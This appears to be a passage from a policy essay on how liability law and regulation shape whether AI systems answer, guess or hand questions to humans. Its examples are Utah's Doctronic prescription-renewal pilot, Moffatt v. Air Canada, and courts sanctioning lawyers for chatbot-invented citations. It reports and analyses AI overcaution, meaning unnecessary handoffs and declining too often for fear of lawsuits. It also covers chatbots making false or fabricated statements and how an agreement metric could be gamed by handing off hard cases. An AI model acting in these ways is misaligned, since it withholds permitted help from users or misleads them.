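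| What happened | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 65.5 |
| AI recommended renewal and only a second doctor agreed | 4.3 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor agreed | 2.2 |
| AI handed over and the doctor agreed | 19.3 |
| AI handed over and the doctor found it overly cautious | 8.7 |

The system made about four unnecessary handoffs for every renewal that neither doctor supported. That ratio may be sensible, because an unnecessary handoff takes up some of a patient's time, while a bad renewal could cause internal bleeding. But the sample was small, and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review.

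Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. It has a financial reason to do so. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, and that patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a doctor. The company normally charges $39 for these visits. If the 28 patients in every 100 whose requests aren't cleared all took one, the company would give away visits worth $1,092 and collect $288 for the other 72 renewals.

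The threat of a malpractice claim, by contrast, encourages handoffs, but how strongly depends on what the company would have to pay. Suppose a handoff costs Doctronic $39. If it expects to pay $10,000 for each bad renewal, it saves money by handing over any case where the risk of one is above 0.4%, but if it expects to pay only $200, the risk has to be above 19.5%.

The second figure comes from Doctronic's terms of service, which capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and disclaimed liability for malpractice. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Doctronic's agreement with the state already preserved patients' right to sue.

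Doctronic says it has a malpractice insurance policy for its AI, the first of its kind. But Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked out whether the company behind such a system has the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because no one had brought them the question.

Utah has also imposed handoffs that don't depend on the system's confidence. The memorandum proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and that any "yes" send them to a doctor. They would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. These rules are useful where a system might be confident but wrong, because a handoff triggered by low confidence would not happen.

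State officials reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit. Doctors remain unhappy with the program, and Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board called for a halt and that none of the program's five overseers was a doctor. The FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought its permission.

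Legion Health, a second company in Utah, faces a stricter standard. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with its AI more than 98% of the time over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's first reviewers agreed with 91% of its recommended renewals. But if only agreement on renewals counts, a company can reach 99% by handing over all but the easiest cases. The state could notice this because it also collects the number of requests each system denies.

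### When a customer sues

Most AI products need no approval, so the main legal reason to avoid wrong answers is the risk of a lawsuit. The best-known example is a small case involving Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel.

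In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its chatbot's statement was false or misleading, that the airline was careless in making it, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A company therefore can't count on a link to the correct information to excuse a wrong answer.

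Abstention would have been a complete defence, because if the chatbot had said it didn't know and offered to pass the question to an employee, there would have been no false statement to sue over. The claim also requires carelessness, so a company that tests its chatbot and hands doubtful questions to employees could argue that it took reasonable care even if the chatbot still made an error.

Liability of this kind is a weak incentive because few people would go to this trouble. Moffatt spent 15 months pursuing less than C$900. If one misled customer in 100 did the same, an error of this size would cost the airline about C$8 on average. The decision also concerned only the airline. A deployer's contract with its vendor determines whether it can recover such a loss, and standard AI contracts make the deployer responsible for checking the output.

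An American court reached the opposite result. In 2023, a journalist using ChatGPT received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could make mistakes, and on the fact that the journalist had not believed the claim. Defamation has its own rules, but this reasoning weakens the incentive to build AI that abstains. If a general warning protects a company as well as a well-timed "I don't know", the company has reason to choose the warning because it is much cheaper.

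### Invented court cases

Judges have punished lawyers many times for filing briefs with legal citations or quotations made up by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and for standing by them when questioned. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations in a brief were fabricated.

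Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a public database of such decisions from around the world. It passed 500 decisions in late 2025 and has kept growing. Many involve people who represented themselves.

Courts impose these sanctions on whoever filed the document. The vendor isn't a party to the case, so it loses money only if lawyers respond by switching to a tool that indicates when it can't find a precedent. Lawyers have good reason to switch. The other side can look up a citation in minutes, so an invented one is far more likely to be caught than a wrong answer about bank fees, and judges don't fine lawyers for citing one case fewer. Yet the number of these incidents has risen. Some filers probably don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, so the threat of a fine doesn't deter them.

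### Europe's new product liability law

From December 9, 2026, people in the European Union should be able to sue the makers of defective software in the same way as the makers of other defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from that date.

The claimant must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link too difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The court must also presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

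The maker of the finished product is liable, and the maker of a defective component can be too, so a model developer could be liable for a health chatbot that another company built on its model. If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer. None of these companies can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, so the standard disclaimers that protect vendors against claims from business customers won't protect them here.

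The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. Someone who took a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice could claim, but Moffatt and the bank's customer with the unexpected fee could not.

It isn't obvious when guessing would be a defect. Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so showing that a rival chatbot declined the same question wouldn't by itself prove a defect. A chatbot marketed for medical use would probably be easier to challenge than a general one, since courts must consider how the company presented the product and how people could be expected to use it.

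The directive could also penalise silence when a product's purpose is to prevent damage, because courts must take into account any failure to do so. A program sold to warn of dangerous drug combinations might therefore be defective if it failed to flag one. Answering "I can't tell, ask your pharmacist" would probably carry less legal risk for its maker than silence or a false reassurance.

Governments have been slow to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and reports no known progress in Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta. Germany's parliament adopted its law in October. In countries that miss the deadline, injured people will generally have to use older rules for a while, because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private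 parties.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return and a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough.

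| Legal route | Who pays | What the claimant must prove | Purely financial losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in Moffatt's case | The company that offered the chatbot | Duty of care, false or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance, loss | Covered |
| New EU product liability law | The maker of the product or component, or sometimes the importer | Defect, damage, causal link | Not covered |
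| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Whoever was at fault under national law | Fault and damage, with some help in proving the causal link | Would have depended on national law |

The withdrawn directive would have mattered most for losses like an unexpected fee, which the new product liability law leaves out.

In the United States, members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems. To qualify, developers would have to publish certain information about how the systems work and where they fail.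 Neither bill appears to have become law.

### Publishing an accuracy figure

The AI Act regulates accuracy more lightly. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must state that level in the instructions. It also requires a design that lets people oversee the system and override its output. A chatbot that answers questions about bank fees wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

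The Act doesn't say which measure of accuracy to use, so a provider could pick one that favours guessing or one that favours declining too much. European standards bodies could fix this by requiring providers to report both coverage and the selective error rate whenever a system can decline to answer.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act this year to delay them until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The delay also weakens the product liability law for now. Under that law, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, but a breach of the accuracy duty can't trigger this presumption until the duty applies.

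### Forbidding the answer

Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that bans AI from conducting therapy with clients or making treatment decisions by itself. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work and some other support. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material.

A bill in New York would cover many more subjects. It would make a chatbot's owner liable for damage when the chatbot gives substantive advice that only a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, may legally give. Telling users they are talking to a machine would not be a defence. By contrast, Perrone reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI.

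A ban produces policy refusals instead of abstention. The company must stop the system from answering even when the system is 99.9% likely to be right, so under the ban it gains nothing by teaching the system to judge its own uncertainty. The company may also have its chatbot decline questions near the boundary of the ban, such as a request for ways to sleep better after a bereavement.

The results from Utah allow a rough estimate of a ban's effects. Per 100 requests, a ban would have prevented about two renewals that neither doctor supported. It would also have sent patients back to the ordinary system for about 70 renewals that at least one doctor supported. By that count, a ban would be better only if a bad renewal did more than about 32 times as much harm as making someone wait for a doctor. That is quite possible for a blood thinner but unlikely for an allergy pill, so Utah's approach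 of excluding the most dangerous drugs and requiring handoffs for others seems better than treating them all alike.

The case for a ban may be stronger for therapy than for prescription renewals. A renewal is a single decision that a doctor can review the same day. Harm from bad therapy may build up over months of conversation without any one answer being clearly wrong, which would leave the system no particular point at which it should decline to answer.

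### Does the law reward too much silence?

Moffatt could sue over a wrong answer, but a customer who gets no answer usually can't sue anyone. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore have its AI decline to answer far more often than users would want. A similar imbalance led some surgeons to avoid very sick patients once their patients' death rates became public.

Suppose a right answer to a medical question is worth $50 to a user with nobody else to ask, and a wrong one does $1,000 of harm. The user should want an answer if the system is more than 95.2% likely to be right. The vendor earns $1 per answer and pays the full $1,000 whenever a wrong answer leads to a successful claim.

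| Wrong answers that lead to a successful claim | Vendor's confidence threshold |
|---|---|
| All | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 48 | 95.2% |
| 1 in 1,500 | None: it answers everything |

The objection is right about the first two rows. But the last row uses Zellinger and Thomson's estimate of how often diagnostic errors lead to lawsuits, and at that rate the vendor would guess far too much. Because claims against AI companies are so rare, I think current law probably causes more guessing than silence for ordinary questions. Companies may still overreact to the risk of one enormous verdict, particularly in medicine.

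AI companies can also respond without changing the system. In October 2025, many people read an update to OpenAI's usage policies as a ban on medical and legal advice from ChatGPT. The policies required users to involve a licensed professional when seeking tailored advice of that kind, but OpenAI said that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed.

One remedy is to make an AI's failure to answer count against the company. The eye trial did this by counting patients without a result, and Doctronic does it by offering a free visit with a doctor when the AI doesn't clear a request. A regulator could require other medical services to provide someone who can answer when their AI declines. This wouldn't work for a free general chatbot, whose owner couldn't afford to supply a doctor for every medical question. It can also encourage companies to decline too rarely, since the free visits give Doctronic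 a reason to approve more renewals.

Another is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability if they take certain precautions. The RISE Act would offer one in return for disclosure, which doesn't directly reduce guessing. A rule that served users better would protect a company that tests its system on realistic questions, hands over those below a stated confidence threshold, and keeps records that a court can check. The company should also have to show that the system doesn't decline too often. But people harmed by the remaining errors would get no compensation. In Europe, such a rule couldn't apply to product liability claims without a change to the directive, which forbids national laws that limit what companies owe injured people.

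Courts and regulators can also compare an AI system with the care people would otherwise get. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists examining patients directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of those with diabetic eye disease, and note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended examinations. So specialists might find at most 37 of every 100 people with the disease. If all 100 took the AI test, it would find about 83, even counting every missing result as a miss. Not everyone would take the test or follow up a referral, but a regulator that looked only at the system's errors would overlook most of the people the system could help.

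Utah officials used this argument for Doctronic. Their memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and notes that Utah pharmacists may already give some emergency refills without a doctor's approval or full medical records. The officials also acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because a pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and missing records matter most in long-term illness.

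Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months, so a good doctor may catch something the AI misses. But about 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and a handoff helps them only if a doctor is available to take over.
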